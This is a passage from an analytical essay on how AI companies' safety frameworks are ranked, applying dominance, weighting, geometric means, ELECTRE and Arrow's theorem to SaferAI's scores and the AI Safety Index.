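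The ordering also limits where each company could place in a complete ranking. A company's best possible rank is one more than the number of companies that dominate it, and its worst is twelve minus the number it dominates.

| Company | Companies it dominates | Companies that dominate it | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 0 | 1–3 |
| OpenAI | 9 | 0 | 1–3 |
| G42 | 5 | 1 | 2–7 |
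| Meta | 2 | 1 | 2–10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 2 | 3–10 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 2 | 3–10 |
| Amazon | 2 | 3 | 4–10 |
| xAI | 0 | 2 | 3–12 |
| NVIDIA | 2 | 3 | 4–10 |
| Magic | 0 | 5 | 6–12 |
| Naver | 0 | 6 | 7–12 |
| Cohere | 0 | 8 | 9–12 |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can be ranked above the other without weights, but one of them comes first under any positive weights. Anthropic dominates every company except OpenAI and Meta, so it could fall to third only if both passed it. Cohere can't rank higher than ninth.

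SaferAI's overall scores put Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA in the middle of its table, from fourth to ninth place, but dominance does not rank any two of these six against each other. The order of these six, half the companies in the table, therefore depends entirely on SaferAI's weights.

xAI has the widest range. It has 22% for risk identification, well above the median, but its 5% for risk treatment is the lowest score of all, so it dominates nobody. If nearly all the weight went to risk treatment, xAI would come last.

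Dominance allows xAI to rank third, but no weighted average of the four scores can put it higher than fourth. To rank third, xAI would have to beat both Meta and G42. It leads Meta only on governance, and only by one point, so it needs governance to have more than half the weight. It trails G42 by 22 points on governance, so to beat G42 it needs governance to have less than a fifth of the weight. A more complicated way of combining the scores could still put xAI third.

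### Adding dimensions

Two items that each lead on some dimension are unranked, and they stay unranked when another dimension is added because both keep their leads. A pair ranked by dominance becomes unranked if the new dimension favours the lower item. Only a pair tied on every existing dimension can become ranked.

Governance has this effect in SaferAI's data. Dominance on the other three dimensions alone would rank 43 pairs, including Google DeepMind above G42. Adding governance, on which G42 scores 26 points higher, leaves that pair and nine others unranked. Whoever chooses the dimensions can therefore create or prevent rankings without choosing any weights. Brüggemann and Patil recommend checking what each indicator contributes to the ordering before deciding whether to keep it.

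Splitting a dimension into parts has a similar effect. If A is at least as high as B on every part, it is at least as high on their average, but A can also have the higher average while being lower on some parts. SaferAI's four dimensions consist of 13 narrower ones, which consist of the 65 criteria.

| Level of detail | Pairs ranked, of 66 |
|---|---|
| 4 dimensions | 33 |
| 13 narrower dimensions | 8 |
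| 65 criteria | 0 |

The eight pairs still ranked after the first split are Anthropic over Microsoft, Naver and Cohere; OpenAI over Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver and Cohere; and G42 over Cohere. These rankings hold under any weights on the 13 narrower dimensions.

Even Anthropic and Cohere, the companies with the highest and lowest overall scores, can't be ranked by comparing them on each criterion, because Cohere scores higher than Anthropic on three of them: prioritizing severe and probable risks, watching for changes in risk outside the company, and looking for new kinds of risk after a model's release. Together, these three make up less than 2% of the total weight.

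### Coarser scores

Rounding scores or sorting them into grades can turn a small lead into a tie but can't reverse a lead. So it never makes a ranked pair unranked, but it can make an unranked pair look ranked by erasing the lower-ranked item's only lead.

The top two companies in the Summer 2026 *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI, can't be ranked on their underlying scores without weighting the domains, although Anthropic dominates by letter grade. It has a higher grade than OpenAI in four of the six domains and the same grade in the other two. One of the ties is in risk assessment, where both have a C+, but the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI leads that domain because it tests for a broader set of dangers and works with more varied outside testers. In the previous edition, Anthropic had the best score in every domain, so it dominated OpenAI in December 2025 but no longer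 did by July 2026, a change that the letter grades alone don't show.

Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, are a second case. Alibaba Cloud has a D- for governance and Z.ai has an F, and their other grades are the same, so Alibaba Cloud dominates by letter grade. But Z.ai has the higher overall score, 0.88 to 0.87. The overall score is a plain average of the six domain scores, so Z.ai must score higher in at least one domain where the two companies have the same letter. Dominance by letter grade ranks 31 of the index's 36 pairs, and at least two of those rankings, this one and the one in the first case, come from the grading scale.

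Rounding to whole percentages also affects the count of 33 for SaferAI. Microsoft and Cohere both have 7% for risk identification, and Microsoft leads on the other three dimensions, so it appears to dominate Cohere. Recalculating from the criteria gives Cohere 7.4% and Microsoft 7.0% for risk identification, so the pair is unranked when scores are not rounded.

High agreement between an index's dimensions doesn't always mean its ranking is reliable. An index with three broad dimensions and five letter grades could rank nearly every pair by dominance, mostly because it records so little detail.

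### Weights inside the scores

The 33 rankings are arguably not free of weights, since none of them holds when the comparison uses all 65 criteria. Dominance avoids weighting governance against risk treatment, but the score for each dimension is itself a weighted average of marks, and SaferAI chose both the weights and the spacing between marks. For instance, Anthropic dominates Google DeepMind on the four dimensions, although Google DeepMind scores higher for classifying known risks, by 43% to 38%. Anthropic leads on risk identification as a whole because SaferAI gives the same weight to modelling how risks lead to harm, where Anthropic is 16 points ahead.

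This objection is correct. The 33 rankings hold only for readers who accept SaferAI's judgment within each dimension, though they need not accept its judgment of how much each dimension matters relative to the others. Accepting only the first is reasonable, because the parts of one dimension have more in common than separate dimensions do. Two people who disagree about whether governance matters more than safeguards may still agree on roughly what makes governance good. More sceptical readers can use the eight rankings that still hold on the narrower dimensions.

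However, a reader who refuses all weights and accepts only the order of the marks on each criterion can't say that Anthropic's framework is stricter than Cohere's, though most people would regard that as obvious. With enough criteria, almost any policy will beat its rival on at least one, so dominance can rank very few pairs.

### Pairs that people want ranked

Dominance also does not rank the pairs that people argue about, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, or Meta and Google DeepMind. It does rank OpenAI and Naver, but people rarely argue about pairs like that.

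People argue about two frameworks when each has something the other lacks, and a single score doesn't show what they disagree about. *Partial Order as Decision Support between Statistics and Multicriteria Decision Analyses* gives an example from a comparison of child well-being in European countries. Ireland ranked first under each of three sets of weights, despite a strikingly bad result on one of the three indicators. A government that read only the final ranking would have had no reason to address that result. Similarly, xAI's overall score of 16% doesn't show that its framework has almost nothing on safeguards.

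Some users need a complete ranking, and Brüggemann and Patil describe a way to get one without weights. The method is to list every complete ordering that respects dominance and average each item's rank across them. Among Anthropic, OpenAI, G42 and Meta, dominance requires only that Anthropic be above G42 and OpenAI above Meta. Six orderings satisfy both conditions. Across these, Anthropic and OpenAI each have an average rank of 1.67, and G42 and Meta each average 3.33.

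This method avoids choosing weights, but it assumes that every permitted ordering is equally plausible. For the full list of companies, it would count orderings that put xAI third, although no weighted average can produce them. It also ignores the size of each lead, so a company that trails on a dimension by one point does no better than one that trails by thirty.

### Narrow leads

Meta leads xAI by 15 points on risk treatment and by smaller margins on risk identification and risk analysis. But xAI leads on governance, 16% to 15%, so the two can't be ranked without weights. If the scorers had given Meta 25% instead of 0% for having a board committee that oversees risk, its governance score would have risen by 2.5 points and it would have led xAI in all four categories. SaferAI's marks have changed by more than that before.

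A natural remedy is to ignore deficits within a margin of error. With a margin of one point, Meta ranks above xAI and Amazon above Magic, bringing the total to 35. With a wider margin, the ranking can become inconsistent. If deficits of up to four points are ignored, xAI ranks above Magic despite trailing by three points on risk treatment, and Magic ranks above Cohere despite trailing by four. But these deficits add up, so xAI trails Cohere by seven points, which exceeds the margin and leaves the two unranked.

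Sorting the scores into bands avoids that inconsistency, since two scores in the same band count as equal. But it brings back the problem with letter grades, because 19% and 20% may fall into different bands while 20% and 29% share one.

Scoring errors can also undermine the rankings that dominance does produce. OpenAI dominates Meta but leads it by only one point on risk analysis. G42 also leads Amazon by only one point on risk treatment. Six of the 33 rankings depend on a tie or a one-point lead on some dimension. Ideally, scorers would report how likely it is that no other company truly dominates a given company. *Partial Order as Decision Support* lists a test of this kind among the field's unmet needs.

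### Ranges of weights

The other remedy is to rule out extreme weights. Under dominance, a one-point lead on one dimension can block a ranking because someone might care about almost nothing else. Few people who think all four dimensions belong in the comparison would give one of them 97% of the weight.

Sen used a similar idea in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) to compare gains and losses between people. Nobody needs an exact measure of happiness to conclude that the Romans lost more from the burning of their city than Nero gained from watching it, because every reasonable way of weighing his pleasure against their suffering gives that answer. The partial ordering ranks more pairs as the range of weights that people accept narrows.

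The same can be done for the twelve frameworks by setting a minimum weight for each dimension. With a minimum of 15%, the most uneven weights allowed are 55% for one dimension and 15% for each of the other three. A company that scores higher than another under all four of these weightings also scores higher under every other allowed set of weights, so four calculations are enough to check each pair.

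| Minimum weight for each dimension | Pairs ranked, of 66 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| 5% | 35 |
| 15% | 51 |
| 20% | 58 |
| 25% (equal weights) | 66 |

A minimum of 15% narrows xAI's possible ranks from 3rd–12th to 6th–9th. Most of the 51 rankings are not very close, but some are, and rounding could undo a few of them.

A minimum weight is still a judgment about what matters, but it is easier to defend than exact weights. People who disagree about whether governance deserves 20% or 40% can both accept that it deserves at least 15%. Even a minimum of 20%, which leaves very little room for disagreement, is not enough to rank Anthropic against OpenAI or Meta against Google DeepMind.

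## Weights, and whether strength in one place excuses weakness in another

With equal weights on SaferAI's four dimensions, Anthropic's framework leads OpenAI's by 34.25% to 33.25%. OpenAI is ahead by six points on risk identification and seven on risk analysis, while Anthropic is ahead by three on risk treatment and 14 on governance. The average lets Anthropic's governance make up for its weaker risk analysis. This is called compensation, and methods of combining scores differ mainly in how much of it they allow.

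### The exchange rate in an average

Most people read a weight as a statement of how important a dimension is. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove that in an average a weight can only be an exchange rate. Suppose a framework loses one point on dimension j, and S is the number of points it must gain on dimension r to keep the same overall score. The loss lowers the score by wⱼ and the gain raises it by wᵣ × S, so

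S = wⱼ / wᵣ

With equal weights, a one-point gain in governance offsets a one-point loss in risk treatment. If governance has 40% of the weight and the other dimensions 20% each, the same gain offsets a two-point loss. The rate is the same whether risk treatment falls from 90% to 89% or from 1% to 0%.

The lead between two companies therefore depends on the rate. If governance has weight g and the other three dimensions share the rest equally, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is

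14g − 10(1 − g)/3

This is zero when g is about 19%, and OpenAI ranks first if governance gets less weight than that. With equal weights, Microsoft leads Amazon by 18.25% to 17.75%, but Amazon moves ahead when the weight on governance falls below about 14%.

### Three ways to combine the scores

For scores x₁ to xₙ, with weights that add up to 1, the usual rules are:

- arithmetic mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ
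- geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ
- worst-dimension score = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

The arithmetic mean allows full compensation. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), gives the example of one country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 and another with four scores of 6. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is only 2.14. The geometric mean allows partial compensation, because the lower a score is, the more the other scores must rise to offset the loss of a point from it. A score of zero on any dimension makes the geometric mean zero. The worst-dimension rule allows no compensation and uses no weights.

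Applied to SaferAI's dimension scores with equal weights, the three rules give these results:

| Company | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Worst dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.25 | 32.4 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 33.25 | 33.0 | 28 |
| G42 | 24.25 | 23.0 | 17 |
| Meta | 21.25 | 20.8 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 20.5 | 19.7 | 12 |
| Microsoft | 18.25 | 15.9 | 7 |
| Amazon | 17.75 | 17.1 | 11 |
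| xAI | 16.0 | 13.9 | 5 |
| NVIDIA | 15.5 | 14.9 | 11 |
| Magic | 11.0 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Naver | 10.0 | 9.2 | 7 |
| Cohere | 7.75 | 7.4 | 5 |

Three pairs of neighbouring companies swap places when ranked by the geometric mean. OpenAI passes Anthropic, Amazon passes Microsoft, and NVIDIA passes xAI. In each pair, the company that moves up has more even scores. The gaps are small enough that rounding errors in SaferAI's scores could reverse the OpenAI and NVIDIA swaps if they mostly favoured one side. Amazon would stay ahead of Microsoft whatever the rounding error.

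xAI's 5% for risk treatment shows the difference between the two means. If that score fell to 4%, xAI would need to raise its risk identification from 22% to 23% to keep its arithmetic mean, but to 27.5% to keep its geometric mean. The geometric mean also gives a company more reason to repair its weakest area, as the OECD handbook points out. Five more points on risk treatment would raise xAI's geometric mean from 13.9 to 16.5, while five more on risk identification would raise it only to 14.6. The arithmetic mean would reward both improvements equally.

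The worst-dimension rule is too extreme for most purposes because it ignores every score but the lowest. Microsoft and Naver tie at 7, although Microsoft dominates Naver on SaferAI's rounded scores. Comparing the second-worst scores can break such ties, but a company would still gain nothing from improving its other scores until its worst score caught up.

### Whether equal weights are neutral

The OECD handbook points out that equal weights are still weights, however neutral they look, and that they can hide the lack of any evidence or agreement to support the choice. If two dimensions largely measure the same thing, equal weights also count it twice.

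Munda and Nardo add that the exchange rate depends on the scale of the scores as well as on the weights. One common way of rescaling gives the leader on each dimension 100 and everyone else a percentage of the leader's score. For the top two companies, that gives:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 81 | 100 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 75 | 100 |
| Risk treatment | 100 | 93 |
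| Risk governance | 100 | 71 |
| Arithmetic mean | 89 | 91 |
| Worst dimension | 75 | 71 |

Rescaling reverses the earlier results, even though the weights are still equal. OpenAI now has the higher average, and Anthropic's weakest dimension now scores higher than OpenAI's. Neither scale is obviously wrong. SaferAI's original scores measure how close a framework comes to an ideal, and the rescaled scores measure how close it comes to the best existing framework. The geometric mean still puts OpenAI first, because dividing every framework's score on a dimension by the same number can't change the ranking it produces.

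Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a university dean who weights publications, teaching and administrative work equally. If the variance of the publication scores is seven times that of each of the others, and the three are unrelated, publications account for 78% of the variation in overall scores. Giving all three the same variance doesn't fully solve the problem. If good teachers also tend to do well on administration, with a correlation of 0.7, teaching scores considered alone explain about 66% of the variation in overall scores, while publication scores considered alone explain about 23%.

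SaferAI's scores have a milder version of this problem. Risk treatment and governance together have half the weight, but a standard calculation, which Paruolo and colleagues also describe, shows that they account for about 63% of the variation in the twelve overall scores. Companies differ more on those two dimensions than on the others. An index builder could try to correct this by changing the weights, but Paruolo and colleagues found that relationships among the scores often make it impossible to give each dimension its intended influence.

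Another supposedly neutral method, known as "benefit of the doubt", scores each competitor using the weights that suit it best. Nobody can then complain of unfair weights, but the method often produces ties for first place. In an example from the OECD handbook, Finland, Sweden and the United States all get the maximum score. Anthropic and OpenAI would also tie for first, since each leads on two dimensions.

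Equal weights are easy to explain, and they may still be sensible when nobody can justify anything better. But a company that ranks lower because of them can fairly ask why a point for governance should count exactly as much as a point for risk treatment.

### Whether experts can supply the weights

Experts could set the weights. In the method that the OECD handbook calls budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the dimensions, and the average for each dimension becomes its weight. This is quick and transparent, and expert involvement may make the index more credible. It works for up to about ten or twelve items, so experts could use it for SaferAI's four dimensions but hardly for all 65 criteria. The handbook also warns that experts may give more points to problems they consider urgent than to those they consider important. A security specialist who thinks AI companies do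 too little to prevent theft might give security 50 points for that reason alone.

Another problem is that experts usually rate how important each dimension is, while the average uses their ratings as exchange rates between dimensions. Munda and Nardo think that only one method avoids this mismatch. It asks an expert to adjust two imaginary cases until they seem equally good. Suppose an expert thinks that a framework with 40% for risk treatment and 20% for governance is as good as one with 30% and 40%, all else being equal. Ten points of risk treatment are then worth 20 of governance, so risk treatment should have twice the weight. Three such judgments would fix the weights of all four dimensions. Munda and Nardo concede that this is much harder than asking about importance. It also requires scores without uncertainty, and SaferAI's scores are uncertain.

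The method of asking experts for weights also affects the ranking. The OECD handbook tests several weighting methods on an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. Two of them rely on expert judgment. In one, experts divide a budget of points among the indicators, and in the other they compare the indicators in pairs.

| Country | Equal weights | Budget allocation | Paired comparisons |
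|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Norway | 12 | 13 | 16 |

Some weights also depend on questions outside the experts' field. The handbook says that when an index combines economic, social and environmental goals, ordinary voters should weigh them. An engineer can judge whether one security measure stops more thefts than another, but expertise in AI doesn't settle how much weight the public's right to information should get relative to a company's internal safeguards, because that is partly a political question.

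Experts are probably more useful for narrowing the range of weights than for choosing one set. If nearly all of them gave governance at least 20%, for example, that would rule out many of the weights that put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic.

### An audit of a real AI index

Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, rank 135 countries and publish an unusually full test of their own choices. Of the index's three pillars, AI policy has 60% of the weight, the work of civil society organisations 10%, and enabling conditions such as the rule of law and data protection 30%. The weights build on those of the first edition, for which the core team divided 100 points among the pillars. Adeleke and colleagues gave civil society a low weight partly because its influence on policy is indirect and partly because the data are uneven. They hope to raise it when better data become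 available. The 10% therefore partly reflects the state of the data, though a reader could easily mistake it for a judgment about importance.

Independent auditors recalculated the ranking with 47 models. Forty-two combined seven ways of rescaling the data with three sets of weights (the index's own, equal and random) and two ways of averaging the pillars. The other five used only the order of the countries. The ranking was stable at the top and bottom but much less so in the middle. Rescaling the data made little difference as long as the auditors kept the arithmetic mean. Equal weights moved some countries a long way, and the geometric mean changed the ranking most, especially with equal weights. The geometric mean penalises uneven scores, and many countries have very uneven ones, with zeros on some indicators. Its effect was large even though the auditors had softened the penalty by adding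 50 to every pillar score before multiplying.

| Country | Published rank | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 |
| Germany | 6 | 6–8 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26–49 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |
| Chad | 133 | 133–134 |

China and South Africa are 35 places apart, but their intervals overlap, which makes the gap look much less reliable. The overlap doesn't prove that South Africa ranks ahead of China in any single model. China's published rank is near the top of its interval and South Africa's is near the bottom, so the index's own weights may have raised China's rank and lowered South Africa's.

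The intervals also understate the uncertainty. They come from the 15 linear models that use arithmetic means, after the auditors removed each country's highest and lowest rank. These models are easier to interpret and closer to Adeleke and colleagues' own method, as they explain, but they leave out the geometric mean, which mattered most. Arithmetic means let good policy make up for a weak civil society, so the intervals are of little use to a reader who doubts that it does. Even among the linear models, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places.

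Rankings in other indices change less when the method changes. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates countries' preparedness for the possibility of sentient AI, had a rank correlation of 0.995 with its equal-weights version and 0.982 with a version that used a geometric mean. But the equal-weights test barely changed the weights, because the heaviest categories went only from 20% to 16.7% each. The same test changed the weights in Adeleke and colleagues' index much more, from 60%, 10% and 30% to a third each.

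The Global Index on Responsible AI assesses AI governance from a human-rights perspective and includes factors such as the affordability of devices, so a country's rank, such as China's 42nd place, doesn't show how strict its AI rules are. When the auditors removed indicators one at a time, removing the share of energy from low-carbon sources changed the ranking most.

### Safeguards that nothing can replace

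Some people reject averages altogether because they think certain safeguards are essential. If thieves can copy a model's weights, they can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring, and public reporting, however good, will not stop them.

This is a good argument against the arithmetic mean. According to the OECD handbook, adding up scores makes sense only if the trade-off between two dimensions doesn't depend on the others. Its counterexample is a group of acidifying pollutants that together harm plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. AI safeguards depend on one another in a similar way, since a filter is much more useful when the model behind it is secure. Laws, too, sometimes don't allow strength in one area to make up for weakness in another, as in Illinois's test for federal rules.

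But the argument doesn't apply to every missing item. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 0% for involving internal auditors. If internal audit were essential, all seven frameworks would be worthless, including some that most readers would think clearly better than others. A company may also reach the same goal in another way, as some of SaferAI's criteria allow. Which items are essential also depends on the model, since protecting weights against theft does nothing once the company has published them.

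Adeleke and colleagues compromise. If a government uses AI systems that the index classes as an unacceptable risk, they multiply the country's score by 0.96 for one such system, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.9 for four or more. They want to keep strength elsewhere from fully offsetting documented misuse. However, a high enough score elsewhere can still outweigh the penalty. A country that would otherwise score 80 gets at least 72 however many of these systems its government uses, which puts it ahead of a country that uses none and scores 70.

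### Vetoes and the verdict "incomparable"

Bernard Roy, a French researcher, developed a family of methods called ELECTRE from the late 1960s for decisions in which full compensation seemed wrong. Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, describes the oldest and simplest version. It compares two items at a time and treats the weights as votes. For items A and B, with weights that add up to 1,

c(A, B) = the total weight of the dimensions on which A scores at least as high as B

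A outranks B, meaning that A is at least as good overall, if two conditions hold:

1. c(A, B) is at least s, the majority required.
2. On no dimension does B lead A by more than that dimension's veto threshold.

If A outranks B and B does not outrank A, A ranks higher. If each outranks the other, they count as equal, and if neither does, they count as incomparable. Setting s to 1 requires a unanimous vote, which reduces the method to dominance.

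Suppose a ranking gives four dimensions equal weight. Framework R has excellent reporting but no security, while framework Q is fairly good on all four.

| | R | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 95 | 50 |
| Security | 0 | 55 |
| Deployment safeguards | 70 | 60 |
| Governance | 75 | 60 |
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 56.25 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 56.1 |
| Worst dimension | 0 | 50 |

The arithmetic mean puts R first, and the other two rules put Q first. For ELECTRE, suppose that s is 70% and the veto threshold for security is 40 points. R wins three of the four votes, but Q leads by 55 points on security, so the veto stops R from outranking Q. Q has only one vote, so it can't outrank R either. The two are therefore incomparable, which seems a fair description of the choice. This won't satisfy a regulator who considers a framework without security unacceptable, but that regulator needs a minimum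 standard for security rather than a ranking.

With equal weights on SaferAI's rounded scores, the same 70% majority means that a company must match or beat its rival on at least three of the four dimensions. Without vetoes, this rule ranks 52 of the 66 pairs, compared with 33 for dominance. Meta outranks Google DeepMind because it scores higher on three dimensions. Anthropic and OpenAI each score higher on two, so they are incomparable, though lowering the majority to 50% would make them equal. A veto threshold of 20 points on every dimension changes two results. Google DeepMind no longer outranks G42, which is 26 points ahead on governance, and xAI no longer ties with Google DeepMind, which is 22 points ahead on risk treatment.

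Like dominance, the votes depend only on which option is ahead, which is an advantage when the scores come from judgments about wording. The method also requires less precision than an average. *Electre Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which one option leads another by 8.125 to 8.1, and changing a single score by 0.2 reverses the order. More complex versions of ELECTRE avoid this by ignoring small differences.

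ELECTRE's drawbacks are that it gives no overall score and its pairwise comparisons may not form a single ranking. Meta outranks Google DeepMind, which outranks Amazon, but Meta and Amazon are incomparable. In some versions, adding or removing a third item can reverse the order of two others. Figueira and colleagues reply that such instability shows how weak the evidence for the original order was, and that a stable ranking from an average may not mean much. That is a fair defence of the method as an aid to thinking, but a company that dropped a place because a competitor published a new framework would probably not accept it.

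ELECTRE requires more judgments than an average does, because the user has to choose the required majority and the vetoes as well as the weights. Bouyssou says that it makes little sense to look for the true values of these settings, and recommends testing a range of values before drawing conclusions. The verdict "incomparable" also depends on these choices. Figueira and colleagues use it when there are no clear reasons for calling either item better or the two equal, but better information or a different threshold might provide such reasons.

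## Does a theorem rule out an overall ranking?

ELECTRE's pairwise votes can leave some pairs unranked, and they can also form a cycle. Suppose three invented frameworks, F, G and H, compare as follows.

| Dimension | Strictest | Middle | Least strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | F | G | H |
| Audits | G | H | F |
| Security | H | F | G |

F is stricter than G on two of the three dimensions, thresholds and security. G is stricter than H on thresholds and audits, but H is stricter than F on audits and security. Each framework loses to one of the others, so if they are compared two at a time and the loser is dropped, the final winner depends on the order. Someone who compares F with G and then the winner with H will pick H, while someone who starts with G and H will pick F.

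The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785. Three dimensions can order three frameworks in 216 ways, without ties, and only 12 of those produce a cycle. SaferAI's scores for twelve companies produce no cycle when counting its four dimensions separately. But two of the dimensions, risk identification and risk analysis, both concern how a company assesses risk, and merging them produces a cycle among Meta, Google DeepMind and G42.

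| Company | Risk identification and analysis | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 21.5% | 27% | 12% |
| G42 | 17.5% | 24% | 38% |

Meta now beats Google DeepMind, Google DeepMind beats G42, and G42 beats Meta, each by two dimensions to one.

Cycles can also mislead someone who follows one policy through several revisions. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* gives an example with three pollutants. Their levels are 2, 6 and 3 in the first year, 4, 4 and 4 in the second, and 1, 5 and 5 in the third. Two of the three pollutants rise from each year to the next, so pollution seems to get worse twice. Yet two of the three are lower in the third year than in the first. Similarly, a regulator who compared each version of a framework only with the previous one could conclude that it had been tightened twice, even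 though the final version was weaker than the original on most criteria.

### The theorem

Counting dimensions is only one method, and a better one might avoid cycles. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of a very general kind has some serious defect. He was writing about voters, but the mathematics also applies when the voters aren't people. *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making* (Arrow and Raynaud, 1986) addresses how to rank options by criteria that conflict or have no common measure. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) treats each dimension of a concept, such as democracy or welfare, as if it were a voter.

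For safety frameworks, the theorem has six premises:

1. The method uses only ordinal information about each dimension.
2. It gives a result for any pattern of orders, however strange.
3. It respects dominance, at least in the clearest case: if A is stricter than B on every dimension, A ranks above B.
4. It ranks A against B using only how those two compare on each dimension. Other frameworks make no difference.
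5. No dimension is a dictator, which would mean that a lead on it always put a framework ahead overall.
6. The result is complete and transitive. Transitive means that if A is at least as strict as B, and B at least as strict as C, then A is at least as strict as C.

Arrow proved that no method satisfies all six when there are at least three items to rank.

The proof uses the idea of a decisive group of dimensions. A group is decisive if a framework that is stricter than another on every dimension in the group always ranks higher overall. By the third premise, all the dimensions together are decisive. The main step shows that any decisive group of two or more dimensions contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step eventually leaves a single decisive dimension.

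Suppose, for example, that thresholds and audits are decisive together, and that F, G and H follow the pattern in the first table. G is stricter than H on both dimensions, so G ranks above H. The ranking is complete, which leaves two possibilities for F and H:

- F ranks above H. Only thresholds favour F in this pair, so thresholds have outweighed everything else.
- H ranks at least as high as F. Since G ranks above H, transitivity puts G above F. Only audits favour G over F, so audits have outweighed everything else.

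Under the first possibility, the fourth premise implies that F ranks above H whenever F is stricter on thresholds, wherever G stands. If the order on thresholds is F, H, G from strictest to least strict, and H is stricter than both F and G on the other dimensions, then F ranks above H because of thresholds and H ranks above G by dominance, so F must rank above G. This holds whichever of F and G is stricter on the other dimensions, so thresholds alone decide this pair too. Repeating the argument for the remaining pairs makes thresholds a dictator, which the fifth premise forbids. The second possibility makes audits a dictator in the same way.

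Anyone who publishes a complete and transitive ranking of frameworks, as SaferAI did, has given up at least one of the theorem's other premises, and readers can ask which one and why. The theorem does not rule out that one framework is stricter overall than another, nor does it show that every ranking contains a cycle.

| Method | Premise it gives up |
|---|---|
| Average of marks | Only ordinal information |
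| Points for position in the field | Independence of other frameworks |
| One dimension first, others to break ties | No dictator |
| Majority of dimensions | Transitive result |
| Dominance | Complete result |

### Averages of ordinal marks

SaferAI's method does not satisfy the first premise because it treats its seven marks as quantities. Suppose two frameworks get these marks on three equally weighted criteria.

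| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Q | 25% | 25% | 10% | 20% |

P comes first. But Stelling and colleagues' descriptions of the marks establish only an order. They don't make "substantial detail" (75%) worth three times as much as "limited information" (25%). Someone could just as well number the seven levels from 0 to 6 in equal steps. P would then score 4, 0 and 0, and Q would score 2, 2 and 1, so Q would lead by 5 points to 4.

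The geometric mean has the same weakness. On two criteria, marks of 50% and 50% have a higher geometric mean (50%) than marks of 90% and 25% (47.4%). If the levels are instead numbered from 0 to 6, the second pair has the higher mean, 3.2 compared with 3.

*Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* defines a statement as meaningful if its truth doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. "P has a higher average than Q" is not meaningful in this sense if the marks are only ordinal. An average of the letter grades in Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung's *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) would have the same problem.

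SaferAI's seven levels have the same descriptions on every criterion, so a scorer could rank frameworks by their median mark instead of averaging ordinal marks. Q's median is 25% and P's is 0%, and Q stays ahead however one numbers the levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that Arrow overlooked grades of this kind, and that they offer a way around his result. The median discards a lot of information, though, and ties P with a framework that scores zero on everything.

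Taking a median also requires each level to mean the same thing on different criteria. Hedden and Nebel are sceptical of such comparisons, and think it nonsensical to compare how free a country's elections are with how well it protects civil liberties. SaferAI's marks are less vulnerable to this objection as long as they measure how fully a framework covers each topic, because it makes sense to say that a framework covers one topic in more detail than another. It is harder to say that a framework is stricter about audits than about thresholds.

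### Testing the other premises

Few people would give up dominance. One could object that more of something isn't always better, since a very short deadline for reporting incidents could produce careless reports. Hedden and Nebel would redefine the dimension as closeness to the ideal deadline. That makes sense if "stricter" means more protective. If it means permitting less, no change is needed, because a shorter deadline always forbids more.

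The premise that any pattern can occur looks easier to reject, because companies that do well on one dimension tend to do well on others. This tendency makes cycles less likely but does not rule them out. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle if the number of voters is odd, the options lie along a line, such as left to right in politics, and each voter likes options less the further they are from a favourite. Among any three options, at least one must then be nobody's last choice. F, G and H break that condition, because each is least strict on some dimension, and so do Meta, Google DeepMind and G42.

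Another objection is that an index has to rank only the frameworks that exist, with the scores they actually have. Hedden and Nebel reply that versions of the theorem apply even to a single set of scores. These versions also assume that the ranking ignores everything about the items except their scores, and that the items are varied enough to cover every possible combination of scores. Twelve frameworks are nowhere near that varied, so the objection is sound for a one-off ranking. It is less helpful to an organisation that wants to fix its method in advance and use it every year, because the method would have to handle whatever companies write in their next frameworks.

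Sports leagues and song contests often give up the fourth premise, independence of other frameworks, by awarding points for position. The best-known method of this kind, the Borda count, gives an item one point for every rival it beats on each dimension and half a point for every tie. On SaferAI's scores, G42 gets 29 points and Google DeepMind gets 25.5. But if only those two companies are ranked, Google DeepMind wins by 3 points to 1, because it leads on every dimension except governance. G42's lead on governance earns it more points in the full ranking because seven other companies fall between the two on that dimension.

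Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. The number of rivals ranked between two companies roughly indicates how far apart they are, which is useful when the marks aren't reliably spaced. Welsch thinks independence matters little when the list of items is fixed, but companies keep publishing new frameworks.

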